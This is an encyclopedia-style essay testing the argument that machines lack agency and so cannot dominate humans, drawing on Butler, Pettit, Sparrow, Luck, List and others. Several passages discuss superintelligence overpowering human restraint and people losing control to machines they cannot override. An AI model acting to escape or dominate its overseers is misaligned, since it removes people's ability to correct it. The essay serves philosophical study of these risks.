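# Could robots dominate humans if machines lack agency and people build them?

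## The argument that machines cannot rule the people who build them

Robot dominance is a hypothetical condition in which machines have roughly the power over humans that humans now have over horses, or that rulers have over their subjects. Writers have imagined it for more than a century and a half. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which artificial workers revolt. Some computer scientists and philosophers now consider some form of robot dominance a real danger, while others think it a remote one.

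There is also a more radical reply, which is that the phrase describes nothing at all. A machine is a thing that people put together and point at a task, and such a thing can no more rule its makers than a hammer can. Spelled out, the reply has five premises:

1. A machine is inert matter.
2. Inert matter has no agency (the capacity to act toward ends), so a machine has none.
3. Only something with agency can dominate anything.
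4. Whatever a machine does, its builders direct.
5. People assemble machines, and people can stop making them.

The conclusion is that robot dominance is not a coherent prospect. "Builders" here takes in everyone who designs, trains, assembles or deploys a machine.

The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 alone, and premise 1 is meant to support premise 2. Premises 4 and 5 deal with doubts that might remain. If someone points to a scheduling program that tells warehouse staff where to walk and how fast, a defender can use premise 4 to answer that the managers give the orders and the program passes them on. If someone worries that machines will one day be everywhere, the defender can use premise 5 to answer that people put them there and could let them run down.

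### Robots, AI models and AI agents

A robot is a software-controlled machine with sensors and moving parts. A welding arm in a car factory may be one, and so is a vacuum cleaner that maps a flat and drives round the furniture. The software matters more than the body for this argument, and people who worry about machines ruling humans often have in mind programs with no body.

For a long time programmers wrote such software mainly as rules. One example is ELIZA, the chat program that Joseph Weizenbaum built in 1966 to imitate a psychotherapist. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (Rehak, 2025) describes how the program put words the user had typed into question patterns that Weizenbaum had prepared, or printed a stock phrase such as "Please go on." Anyone could trace a sentence ELIZA printed to the rule that produced it.

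An AI model works differently. It is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers, and a process called training sets those numbers. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described a very simple case, the draughts-playing (checkers) machines of the 1950s. Such a machine gives each possible move a score by adding up a few quantities, such as pieces won and freedom of movement, each multiplied by a weight:

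score = (weight 1 × pieces gained) + (weight 2 × moves opened up)

In an invented example, a game-playing machine gives a weight of 3 to each piece gained and 1 to each move opened up. A capture that gains one piece but closes off two moves scores 3 − 2 = 1, and a quiet advance that opens two moves scores 2, so the machine advances. The simplest machines keep the weights the programmer set. A learning machine periodically reviews past games and works out which weights would have fitted the wins better than the losses. If it raises the weight for pieces to 5, the capture scores 3 and the machine captures instead. The programmer chose what to count and how to adjust the weights, but nobody wrote a rule in favour of capturing. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this learning, the machines played markedly better than the people who had programmed them.

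Large language models, the kind of AI model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have billions of such numbers, and the people who train them do not decide in advance what each one should measure. Rehak explains that training on a vast amount of writing produces a statistical map of how words go together. Given a user's request, the model computes a likely next word, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. This account adequately describes how the model produces text but barely covers a second stage of training. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a model that has only been fitted to human writing has no goals, and developers typically make it goal-directed afterwards. They train it further on examples of correctly followed instructions, and then on people's ratings of its answers, which changes the numbers so that the model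 tends to give answers people approve of.

Companies call such a model an "AI agent" once they have connected it to tools and left it to work through a task in many steps. For example, a person might ask it to find and fix a fault in a website. The model outputs a command, such as one to open a file, and an ordinary program executes the command and adds the result to the model's input. The model then outputs another command, and the loop continues until the task is finished or someone stops it. The person sets the task, but the steps come from the model's output, and no one may have looked at them beforehand.

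The trade name is not evidence for or against premise 2, because people's standards for agency differ widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) requires only that a system steer reliably toward a target despite obstacles, so a chess program qualifies without anyone having to assume that it wants to win. Rehak requires an agent to have its own intentions and a moment of conscious decision, a standard that no present system comes close to meeting.

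### From Butler to the present

The prediction that machines would rule people came before the argument that they cannot. Samuel Butler, an English writer living in New Zealand, read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after it was published in 1859, according to the editor of his *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). In December 1862 he defended the book in a dialogue in the Press, a Christchurch newspaper, which six months later printed his letter *Darwin among the Machines* (1863) under the name Cellarius. The letter treated machinery as a new kingdom of nature, descended from the lever as animals descend from simpler animals, with usefulness to people in place of natural selection. Butler argued that human beings were building their own successors. He predicted that people would eventually be to the machines what the horse and the dog are to us, and would probably live better for it,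 since we look after our horses and dogs.

In the letter, Butler granted much of premise 5. He wrote that machines could not reproduce, and that until they somehow acquired the means, they depended entirely on people to make more of them. He still predicted their supremacy, calling it "simply a question of time". He thought people also depended on machines, and that more people were bound to tending them every day. He closed by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was no longer possible, people's servitude had already begun. On this view, the power to stop making machines protects people only if they can live without machines.

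Nine years later he expanded the letter into three chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), which quote at length from a treatise that had persuaded an imaginary nation to scrap its machinery. The treatise addresses most of the objections that people still make. *The Book of the Machines*, the first of the three chapters, replies to the point about inert matter that someone observing the young earth, then a hot ball with a cooling crust, would have felt certain that nothing conscious could ever develop from it, yet something did. The example is a reason not to conclude too quickly that machines can never become conscious because they are made of mere matter. But it doesn't help us judge how likely consciousness is to arise this way again, and the first time took an enormously long time.

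In the next chapter, *The Machines*, Butler has an objector argue that machines will always work for our advantage, that man will remain "the ruling spirit", and that any machine that fails to serve will go extinct. The treatise's answer is that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". If people lost every tool and all knowledge of how to make tools, Butler wrote, they would be extinct in six weeks. The chapter also answers the objection that machines cannot reproduce without people by comparing them to clover, which cannot breed without the bee.

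The last of the chapters, also titled *The Machines*, considers the objection that a steam engine has no will of its own. The treatise replies that the engine's driver has none either. He drives because his employers give him food and warmth, much as the engine runs because someone gives it coal and water, and he stops where others have told him to stop. This reply is weaker than it looks, because Butler denies the driver a will without showing that the engine has one. If ruling takes a will and nobody has one, then nobody rules, not even kings, and the word "rule" is no longer useful.

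Butler was a satirist, and it is hard to tell how much of this he believed. He also put the opposing case in the novel, where one Erewhonian answers the treatise by arguing that machines are extra limbs that people keep outside their bodies. On this view, a spade lengthens the forearm, and a train is a giant's foot that five hundred people can own together. A machine is part of whoever uses it, so it has no separate position from which to rule anybody. This is an early argument similar to premise 4.

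By 1960 the case against Butler had become common opinion. Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described what he took to be the popular view that nothing can come out of a machine that people did not put into it, so people remain in control and can step in and redirect it at any time. Wiener wrote that many people had flatly dismissed Butler for this reason. He thought they were wrong, partly because a machine can finish its work before anyone has understood what it is doing. He conceded that the dismissal had been more reasonable in Butler's own day, when machines "involved only power". Arthur Samuel, who had written a well-known checkers program, published a rebuttal to Wiener, also in 1960.

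Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, counts seven general-purpose digital computers in American manufacturing in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later, and traces the anxiety that followed. Some of that anxiety was not about robots. The critic Lewis Mumford wrote of a "megamachine" composed of technology and bureaucracy, and the economist John Kenneth Galbraith wrote of people becoming servants of the machine they had created to serve them. Both complained of rule by something made up largely of human beings, a possibility that the five premises do not address.

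The philosopher Barry Smith and the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe published *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* in 2022. According to the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), they argue that machines cannot have a will and that every AI application rests on human intentions, including the intention to produce random outputs. The second edition (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps the core argument.

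Rehak, who works at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, argues for premises 2 and 4 in particular. On his account, an agent must have an intention of its own, an internal representation of the situation, an alternative it could have taken, a moment of conscious decision and, in the end, responsibility. AI systems get their purposes from outside. When their output varies from one run to the next, it is because developers chose to build in a random element. When a system fails to do its job, the manufacturer alters it, as it would a tool. He also has a practical concern that talk of machines deciding things diverts attention from the companies and authorities that buy and deploy them. A reader can share that concern without accepting any claim about what machines are. Rehak writes that the outcomes of AI systems are primarily the result of design decisions "as long as there is no AGI" (artificial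 general intelligence, a system with the full range of human mental abilities). He doubts that digital computers can ever provide one, but the condition still limits his claim to the present state of engineering.

### Two arguments in one list

That condition shows that the list contains two kinds of premise. Premises 1 to 3 concern the concepts of a machine, agency and domination. If they are true, "a robot that dominates people" is a contradiction, and nobody has to examine a robot to find that out. Premises 4 and 5 make factual claims about how people make and run machines. If a factory turned out robots with no person anywhere in its supply chain, premise 5 would be false, even though no word had changed its meaning. People may have excellent reasons for thinking that such a factory will never exist, but those reasons come from engineering and economics.

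The word "cannot" in "machines cannot rule us" may mean that machine rule is incoherent, physically impossible, or improbable. Something is incoherent when its description contradicts itself, like a married bachelor. It is physically impossible when the description makes sense but the laws of nature rule it out, as with a perpetual-motion machine. We can understand the idea of a wheel that turns forever and drives a mill without fuel, but thermodynamics forbids it. Something is improbable when it is coherent and physically possible but there is little reason to expect it, like twenty heads in a row from a fair coin, which happens about once in a million tries.

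Most published sceptics make a weaker claim than that machine rule is incoherent. Smith and Landgrebe themselves use the perpetual-motion comparison. They argue that human intelligence comes from a complex system that mathematics cannot fully model, so no one can engineer its equal. Their "never" is therefore a claim of mathematical impossibility, similar to physical impossibility. It applies to ruling only if a machine would need intelligence equal to people's to rule them. Rehak concludes that human extinction through an uncontrollable superintelligence is not "to be expected", which is a judgement of probability.

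The other side also uses this comparison. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) report in *Why They Disagree* that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy likens permanent control of a superintelligent system to a perpetual-motion machine, because in his view nobody can build lasting safety. They compare him with Yann LeCun, one of the best-known optimists among AI researchers, who expects countermeasures to keep pace with threats and breakthroughs to spread too quickly for any one party to gain a lasting advantage. In the reasoning they quote, LeCun does not argue that the idea of machines ruling people is incoherent.

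Koçak and colleagues drew these cases from a larger collection of 1,943 conclusions about AI that guests reached on the Lex Fridman podcast. They had several language models break the reasoning into premises and label each one as a definition, a present fact, a forecast, a causal claim or a value. On existential risk, where there were 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones, the two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes. One podcast is a narrow sample, and human coders checked the extracted reasoning for only thirty speakers. Still, the finding suggests that the five-premise argument is unusual, since its first half rests on definitions. Speakers also left about 40 percent of their definitional premises unstated, compared with about 9 percent of their factual ones. A person who treats "machines have no agency" as a matter of definition and a person who forecasts what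 AI agents will be doing in ten years can argue at length while addressing different questions.

Once the two arguments are separated, the strengths of one cannot be used to support the other. The conceptual argument would settle the question permanently if it worked, but it has to hold for every machine anyone could ever build, including machines quite unlike present ones. The factual argument has good evidence for some of its claims, but it can show at most that machines do not dominate people now, or are unlikely to. A defender might try to protect premise 4 from counterexamples by counting whatever a machine does as something its builders directed. That would make the premise true by definition, but no one could then infer from it whether the builders had foreseen the behaviour or could have stopped it.

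Even if premises 1 to 3 are true, they might matter less than they seem to. An avalanche cannot murder anyone, because murder takes intent, but people who live below a slope that could avalanche still have to decide whether to move. Similarly, if only agents can dominate and no machine is an agent, then machines will never dominate anybody in that sense. But this doesn't settle whether people could lose the power to decide what happens to them in a world that machines largely run.

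## What it means for one kind of thing to dominate another

According to premise 3, only something with agency can dominate anything. Whether that is true depends on what "dominate" means. Ecologists who call an ant dominant mean something different from political philosophers who say that slaveholders dominate slaves. People who fear that machines will "take over" may have a third meaning in mind, that humans will no longer be able to decide what happens. Four cases help distinguish these meanings: an invasive ant that displaces native ants, a benevolent slaveholder, a flood, and a market that no one steers.

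### Dominant species

Ecologists define a dominant species by its quantity or by its effect on other species. The Hiroshima University Digital Museum's *Dominant species* gives two textbook definitions based on quantity, as either the most abundant species in an area or a common one with large numbers or a large biomass (the total weight of its living members). *Are dominant plant species more susceptible to leaf‐mining insects?* describes dominant species as the small number that significantly affect the others. Quantity and effect usually go together, because large and numerous organisms change the conditions around them. In a beech wood, the trees take most of the light, so only plants that tolerate deep shade can grow beneath them. But a keystone species also has a large effect on its community, even though it is much less abundant.

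Effect is a more useful measure of dominance than numbers for a comparison with machines. One kind of organism ecologically dominates others if it affects their living conditions more than they affect its own.

The Argentine ant, from subtropical South America, is a well-studied example. According to *Do Dominant Native Ants Outcompete the Invasive Argentine Ant*, its invasion of the Mediterranean probably began in Portugal in the 1890s. It gets a steady supply of sugar from honeydew, a liquid that sap-sucking insects excrete, and it quickly brings large numbers of workers to food. *The Native Ant Lasius niger Can Limit the Access to Resources* distinguishes two ways one species can deprive another of a resource: finding it and using it up sooner (exploitation competition), or keeping the other species away by attacking it or holding a territory (interference competition). Earlier research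 cited in *Impact of the Invasive Argentine Ant in Citrus Agroecosystems* indicates that the number of native ants can fall by more than 90 percent in areas the Argentine ant has invaded.

Ants can dominate an orchard without any ant having a plan for it, and few people think beech trees plan at all. Ecological dominance therefore requires neither aims nor consciousness.

None of the other three cases fits this definition. A flood may drown every ant in the orchard, but neither a flood nor a market is an organism, and slaveholders belong to the same species as the people they enslave. Strictly speaking, the definition also excludes robots, because they are not alive, but that doesn't help premise 3, which is about agency. The ant displaces its rivals by occupying ground, using up food and keeping others away from it, and something that isn't alive could do the same. A very large number of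 machines could leave people with less land, water or electricity even if no machine wanted that result. Whether machines could become that numerous without people choosing to make them is a matter for premise 5.

### Pettit and the kind master

The political meaning comes from ancient Rome. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces it to *dominatio*, the Roman word for the relationship that made a slave dependent on a master's will. Philip Pettit, who teaches at Princeton, is the best-known living defender of republicanism, which in philosophy is the view that a free person is one who has no master. (It has nothing to do with the American party.)

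On Pettit's account, an agent dominates a person in some choice if the agent has the power to interfere in that choice at will, or nearly so. To interfere is to remove one of the person's options, replace it with a different one (for example by attaching a penalty to it), misrepresent it, or credibly threaten to do any of these. The power is "at will" when nothing outside the agent checks it. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about politics but lets the worker say anything at election time. The worker speaks freely only because the employer permits it, so the employer still dominates that choice. The complaint is more serious when the power extends to the basic liberties, such as choosing where to live and whom to associate with, and Pettit then counts the agent as dominating the person, not only one of the person's choices.

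A slaveholder who never gives a harsh order is therefore still a master. His slaves may live as they like for years, but only because he chooses to let them, and he could change his mind tomorrow. For a republican, then, the machines could still dominate people even if they kept them as comfortable as Butler predicted.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018, revised 2025) reports that Pettit and Frank Lovett think only agents can dominate or be dominated. An agent, for them, has a general ability to act intentionally on its beliefs and desires. On this view, invading ants do not dominate native ants, even though biologists say they "interfere" with them, because native ants do not have the kind of choices that concern Pettit. A flood that traps a family upstairs does not dominate them either. They may have fewer options than a slave with an indulgent owner, but they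 don't need anyone's permission.

A group can dominate people, but Christian List and Pettit require that its members share enough beliefs and intentions, and be organised enough, to act together, as a state or a company does. Without this requirement, even a merely possible crowd could dominate people. A class of students could throw their professor out of the room if they all decided to, and a crowd of strangers could do the same to almost anyone. Everyone would then always be dominated, so there would be little point in complaining about it.

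Pettit also holds that the dominator must know about its power, because someone who does not know they have the means to interfere cannot use them at will. The victim may learn of the situation only afterwards. Pettit notes that some other philosophers, such as Philippe Van Parijs, do not think interference has to be done knowingly.

So domination in Pettit's sense requires aims and some knowledge of one's own power. It is less clear that it requires consciousness. A company can dominate its workers, and few people believe that a company has experiences beyond those of its staff. A defender of premise 3 could reply that the staff are conscious, and that somebody within the dominating party has to be. Pettit's definition does not settle the question.

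### Whether domination needs a dominator

Philosophers disagree most about whether the market can dominate people. Suppose the price of cloth falls, and a mill owner has to cut wages or close. She and her competitors may hate doing it, but none of them set the price. Karl Marx thought of capitalism as a system that rules the people who serve it, including owners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises a reading of Marx by the political theorist William Clare Roberts, on which market forces stand to producers much as a master stands to a slave. On his view, producers must make what is most profitable, whatever they think it would be best to make, or lose their place to others who do. They cannot effectively contest this, because bringing out better or cheaper goods only adds to the competition that keeps the market going.

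The best argument for domination without a dominator comes from a similar complaint by American labour writers of the 1880s. A worker who owns no land or tools has to work for somebody. Before she takes a job, no particular employer has power over her, so none of them can be the reason she isn't free to turn them all down. She is unfree because of how a whole society has distributed its property. Rafeeq Hasan generalises the point in *Republicanism and Structural Domination* (2021), arguing that it is the institution of slavery that dominates the slave, and labour law that dominates the worker.

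Republicans reply that institutions give people power and that the people who have it do the dominating. On this view, the law of slavery mattered because it gave a particular man power over other people, and under it the authorities pursued anyone who ran away. The best argument for requiring a dominator is that a complaint of domination is a complaint against someone. Illness and bad weather can restrict a life more than any employer does, yet nobody calls them masters except figuratively. If every severe constraint counted as domination, the word would no longer identify a particular kind of wrong.

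This argument works against the flood but less well against the market. People made the laws and habits behind a market and could have made different ones, which is a reason to blame a market's structure but not a river's. Republicans also have no easy answer about the worker who is still looking for a job. They can say that she will be dominated once she is hired, and that her position until then is unjust in some other way. The two sides then agree about most of the facts, and much of their remaining disagreement is about which wrongs to call domination.

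Dorothea Gädeke argues that individuals can dominate others, but only against a background of norms that give them standing over those people. In *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (2020), she criticises the common republican view that an armed robber in a park clearly dominates his victim. If the robber has just escaped from slavery and the victim is an elderly slaveholder, the robber has the upper hand for a few minutes, but it would be odd to call him the master. By this standard, an armed robot, like the robber, would dominate people only in a society whose laws or customs gave its orders some authority.

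If Marx and Hasan are right, premise 3 is false as it stands, since neither a market nor a labour code has beliefs and desires. It doesn't follow that a robot could be a master, because the structures they describe consist largely of human conduct, and machines would be parts of them. The encyclopedia mentions warehouses where software sets workloads and cuts the hours of staff who fall behind, or dismisses them, usually with no way to appeal. A republican would say that the company dominates its workers through the software, while Hasan would point to the institutions that allow it to. Both can say that the workers are dominated without showing that the software is an agent.

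### Machines as masters

Some philosophers have used premise 3 to argue for automation. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) describes a paper by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who argue that algorithms have no wills and so cannot be dominating agents. A government that replaced officials with algorithms might then dominate its citizens less, since fewer people would have discretion over them and no decision would depend on whether an official was hungry or in a bad mood. Sparks and Jayaram add that if a bank lets an algorithm decide who gets a loan, customers must be able to challenge the result, or the algorithm may just pass on the will of the people who made it.

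Hamilton argues that advertising and social media algorithms already dominate their users, because they influence what people do and think and the users cannot hold anyone to account for it. He says the same of the companies behind the algorithms. The case against the companies is stronger, because Hamilton describes the algorithms as shaping behaviour for the benefit of their creators, and he accepts Pettit's view that unjust interference involves a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices. To show that the algorithms themselves dominate users, he would have to establish that they have intentions.

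In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the Monash University philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) starts from a remark the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made in 1970 about computers that had gained control: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Many researchers who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every field, have concentrated on making sure it would be friendly. Sparrow thinks this misses the point. He assumes for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible, and says he struggles to form an opinion on whether it will arrive.

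Sparrow's argument depends on the idea that a government's power is compatible with its citizens' freedom only if it listens to their reasons and they can stop it when its own reasons fail to convince them. As a last resort, they must also be able to overthrow it. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that such a system could defeat any human attempt to restrain it. If they are right, only the system's own wishes would protect people from it, and they would be like pets with a kind owner. The system could ask for their views before acting, but it could also ignore them. Sparrow argues that even if it were certain never to want to harm people, it could still do so if it wanted to, which is enough for a republican to count it as dominating them. He concludes that anyone who takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously has strong reason to halt the research that might lead to it.

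Sparrow allows one exception, for a machine designed so that it could not even want to act against human interests. He doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, and he is unsure whether a machine that had them would count as an agent. If it did not, then by Pettit's definition it could not dominate anybody. Yet it might run the same power stations and hospitals as a machine that was an agent, and be just as hard to overrule. Sparrow also warns that fixing the machine's motives would make its idea of people's interests more likely to diverge from their own.

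In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry objects that nearly all scenarios of AI domination tacitly assume agents with unified goals like ours, which makes it easy to imagine that they are selfish and aggressive as well. His objection to assuming agency applies to Sparrow's argument, which requires the machine to be an agent. The argument doesn't require the machine to be selfish, because a generous master still dominates.

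In *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), a reply to Sparrow, Morgan Luck points out that the same reasoning would give people grounds to hope that God does not exist. An all-powerful and perfectly good God could interfere in anybody's choices, and no one could overthrow God or meet God as an equal. People who would welcome God's existence therefore have to reject one of Sparrow's premises, and Luck suggests rejecting the premise that we should want to be completely free. He imagines a future in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, sets out to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten it. In that case, a friendly superintelligence that could override people's wishes and stop them would be better than one that could not. Luck also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents unavoidably dominate their children to some degree, and that children would be worse off if nobody had such power over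 them.

Luck's examples show that domination is sometimes better than the alternative, but they give people less reason to accept it from a machine. God is perfectly good by definition, while engineers would have to make a machine good and somehow check that they had succeeded. Children grow up, and legal authorities can intervene if their parents abuse them. People under a superintelligence that turned out to have bad judgement would have no such remedy, which was Sparrow's original complaint. Luck himself is not confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler.

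Neither of them finds anything contradictory in the idea of a machine that dominates people. They disagree about how bad it would be.

### Practical control

Practical control is the ability to decide what happens and to reverse it when one disagrees. The benevolent slaveholder has practical control over his household and also dominates it, but the two can occur separately. A government that its citizens can effectively check may control a great deal without dominating them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of domination without control, from the philosopher Andreas Schmidt. Two exactly matched gunslingers could each shoot the other at any moment. On Schmidt's view each dominates the other, but neither can decide how things will turn out.

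The Argentine ants come closer to having control than one might expect. When native ants return to a source of honeydew, the invaders can drive them off again, restoring the same situation each time. Whether this counts as deciding depends on what deciding means. If it only means steering toward a result and correcting departures from it, an ant colony can decide, and so can a thermostat, but if it means considering alternatives and consciously choosing one, a thermostat cannot. Anything that holds practical control must at least have aims in the thin sense in which a thermostat has a target temperature. A defender of premise 3 would have to argue that it also needs a mind.

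People can also lose control without anyone else gaining it. A flood can leave people unable to decide what happens on their own street, even though the flood itself makes no decisions. Something similar can happen in a market. Every fishing crew on a coast may want to catch less so that the fish stock recovers, but a crew that cuts its catch alone only leaves more fish for the others. If no government can set a limit, the stock collapses even though none of the crews wanted it to.

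A machine could have the same effect. Suppose a program opens and closes a dam's gates according to the water level, the company that installed it has gone out of business, and nobody knows how to override it. The farmers downstream want the gates shut during the harvest, but the program opens them and floods the fields. If only minds can decide, then the program doesn't control the dam and neither does anyone else, but the flood harms the farmers just as much.

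Premise 3 is therefore false of ecological dominance. It doesn't answer the fear of losing practical control either, because people can lose control to something without agency, as in the flood example. The premise is most plausible for domination, provided that Pettit is right and the structural theorists are wrong. Even then, the conclusion follows only if "agency" means the same in premises 2 and 3. For Pettit, a dominator needs beliefs, desires and an awareness of its own power, and a company can qualify. Rehak instead tests for conscious decision, and a machine that fails that test might still meet Pettit's standard.

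## What an agent is, and whether a machine can be one

Premise 1 describes a machine as inert matter, and premise 2 infers that it has no agency. A robot is made of steel, copper, plastic and silicon, none of which has aims. A human body is also made of materials without aims, mostly water with some carbon, nitrogen and calcium. If such materials could never form something with aims, people would have no agency, and by premise 3 no human being would ever have dominated another.

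### Inert matter

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described each cell in the body as a mindless "micro-robot" and a person as roughly a hundred trillion of them and nothing else. List concludes that being mechanical doesn't by itself rule out even free will for an AI system.

Two of the strongest defences of premise 2 accept this point about ingredients. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that no present AI system is an agent and that none is likely to become one. Yet he writes that organisms contain the same chemical elements as non-living things, obey the same physical laws, and differ from them in "organization rather than composition". Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, call their position a version of strict materialism and deny ever having suggested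 that intelligence involves something non-physical.

If a defender means by "inert" that a machine does nothing until someone supplies power and starts it, the need for a supply doesn't distinguish machines from people, who also stop without food. Jaeger offers a better contrast. Someone can store a program, erase it and reload it years later, and it will run exactly as before, whereas a cell has to work constantly to go on existing and falls apart if it stops for long. Some bacteria survive for years as dormant spores, so the contrast isn't perfectly sharp, but it is real. Because it is a contrast in organisation, premise 1 gives premise 2 no support of its own, and the question becomes what kind of organisation agency requires.

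### Four accounts of agency

Some definitions of agency are so broad that premise 2 fails at once. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders count any system that initiates a change in its surroundings as an agent, and they accept that this definition does not distinguish a person from an earthquake. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier objects that "agent" then means no more than "cause". Philosophers, biologists and sociologists have proposed narrower accounts, four of which matter here.

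According to *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025), a common view in philosophy is that agency is the capacity for intentional action, meaning action caused by the agent's own beliefs and intentions. The view owes much to the American philosopher Donald Davidson. It is useful because it separates what people do from what happens to them. Courts need this distinction because they treat a planned crime differently from harm caused by a sleepwalker. As an example of intentional action, List describes a committee member who raises an arm to vote. The intention to vote explains the movement if the arm would have stayed down without that intention, and would still have gone up with it in slightly different circumstances.

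Jaeger grounds agency in self-maintenance, drawing on a line of research that includes a 2009 paper by Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde. On this account, an agent has at least one intrinsic goal, meaning a goal that comes from its own organisation. For example, a bacterium swims toward the food it needs to keep rebuilding itself, and nobody else gave it the goal of continuing to exist. Jaeger says that such agency needs neither thought nor intention. The account's main strength is that it explains how things can be good or bad for a system. Sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it, whatever an observer thinks, whereas nothing is good or bad for a stone.

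Dennett proposed that we find out whether something is an agent by treating it as one. We assume it has certain beliefs and desires, predict that it will do whatever would satisfy those desires, and check how accurate the predictions are. He called this taking the intentional stance. It applies the same standard to people, animals and machines, and doesn't require us to find a special inner property in any of them. Many philosophers object that this makes agency depend on the observer. List therefore treats successful predictions as evidence of agency, not as what makes something an agent, much as a driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive. He also requires that beliefs and desires explain the behaviour clearly better than anything simpler does.

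Ward reports that Zachary Kenton and colleagues used the intentional stance to define agents formally, as systems that adapt their behaviour to achieve their goals. One way to apply this definition is to change what a system's actions bring about and see whether it then acts differently. Suppose an electrician rewires a house so that the heating signal now switches on the air conditioning. A thermostat will keep sending the signal whenever the room is cold, making the room colder, whereas a person working the same switch would soon stop using it.

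Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, object that all of this wrongly assumes agency is a property an individual has. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is a status people confer on one another, and that it involves both flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers controlling one's behaviour, shaping it toward a result and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means that others praise or blame the agent, grant it rights and hold it to duties. They checked six definitions of an agent from 1990s AI research and found that all six included control, but only one included any form of accountability. Their account fits some cases very well. California, for example, has both granted and revoked permission for self-driving cars to operate, and such decisions can change a car's standing while its machinery stays the same.

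The status account has trouble explaining the agency of people whom others refuse to recognise. Slave codes denied enslaved people almost every kind of standing, but enslaved people still planned escapes and carried them out. Timaite and Castelle could answer that enslaved people recognised one another, and that owners who punished them were holding them to account. That helps, but it seems more natural to say that the owners were responding to an ability enslaved people already had. Even if the reply works, the account is awkward for premise 2, because if agency is a status, "machines have no agency" describes how people treat machines now, and a legislature could make it false.

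### Five cases

The accounts often disagree about whether a particular thing is an agent. In the table, "AI agent" means an AI system working through a long task, such as repairing a website.

| | Intentional action | Self-maintenance | Intentional stance | Conferred status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | Barely, for Dennett; no, for List | No |
| Bacterium | No | Yes | Arguable | No |
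| Company | Yes, if groups can have beliefs | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Chess program | Doubtful | No | Yes, for Dennett; no, for List | No |
| AI agent in 2026 | Disputed | No | Often | Rarely |

The thermostat is the usual warning against defining agency too broadly. One can say that it "believes" the room is cold and "wants" it warmer, but describing the switch explains its behavior just as well. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) sort systems into three classes by how they process information. Class I systems turn inputs into outputs and keep no memory. Class II systems have a memory but always process inputs by the same rule. In Class III systems, the rule itself changes as a result of what the system has done. They propose that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all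 of them are. Neither thermostat they list is in Class III, but they put the classical on/off thermostat in Class I and the "bang-bang" thermostat, which is also an on/off device, in Class II, so the boundary between those two classes needs work.

This test doesn't depend on what a system is made of, so a silicon system could pass it. Language models are hard to classify. Their parameters normally stay fixed after training, which suggests Class II, but the text a model has already processed changes how it handles later text.

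List thinks a chess program does not need the intentional stance either, since we could describe it as a rule that assigns a next position to every position on the board. That is true in principle, but nobody playing a strong program can work out that rule, and the best way to predict the program's moves is to assume it is trying to win and will find a good move. List also says that if a system is so complex that other explanations become unworkable, we have the same reason to treat it as an agent that we have with people. A strong chess program may already be such a system, although its agency would be limited to chess.

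Companies fit every account of agency well except the one based on self-maintenance. Economists explain a firm's behaviour by its aims, and courts hold it liable. A firm also replaces staff who leave and earns the money to keep going. This looks a little like metabolism, but the firm does not make its staff, and they keep themselves alive. Companies are a difficult case for anyone who thinks that only living things can be agents.

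The most disputed entry is whether an AI agent acts intentionally. List defines a belief as a representation of how things are and a desire as a representation of how they are to be. He cites Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that a program trained only to predict words might acquire beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found some evidence of such pictures in language models, where individual units reliably encode coordinates in space and time. This finding counts against Rehak's claim that AI systems have no internal representation of their situation, but it has no bearing on his requirement of a conscious decision.

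But language models also give inconsistent answers to different users, and Ward notes that irrelevant features of a request can change what they do. He is more willing to ascribe goals to a system that pursues them consistently across many settings. He thinks agency is necessary for being a person, and when he reviewed the research, he found the evidence on whether present systems could be persons "surprisingly inconclusive".

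In 2023, Van Lier described language models as components of a "collaborative agent" that also includes the human user, because ChatGPT produced nothing without a request and a person had to judge whether the result made sense. List replies that an agent may be dormant between tasks, like a hibernating animal. He imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for months and responds to threats nobody had listed in advance. Van Lier's description fits a chatbot that answers one question at a time better than it fits a system that takes a hundred steps before anyone checks its work.

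Timaite and Castelle would still not call an AI system an agent. They ask whether users would blame an AI agent for a failure, accept its explanation of what it had done, or give it a present and expect one back. They consider blame pointless when a model cannot go on learning from it, and they cite evidence that a model's explanations may have little to do with how it produced its earlier output. Like Rehak, they worry that talk of machine agents takes attention away from companies, which could use such talk to escape liability.

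### What a cell does that a computer does not

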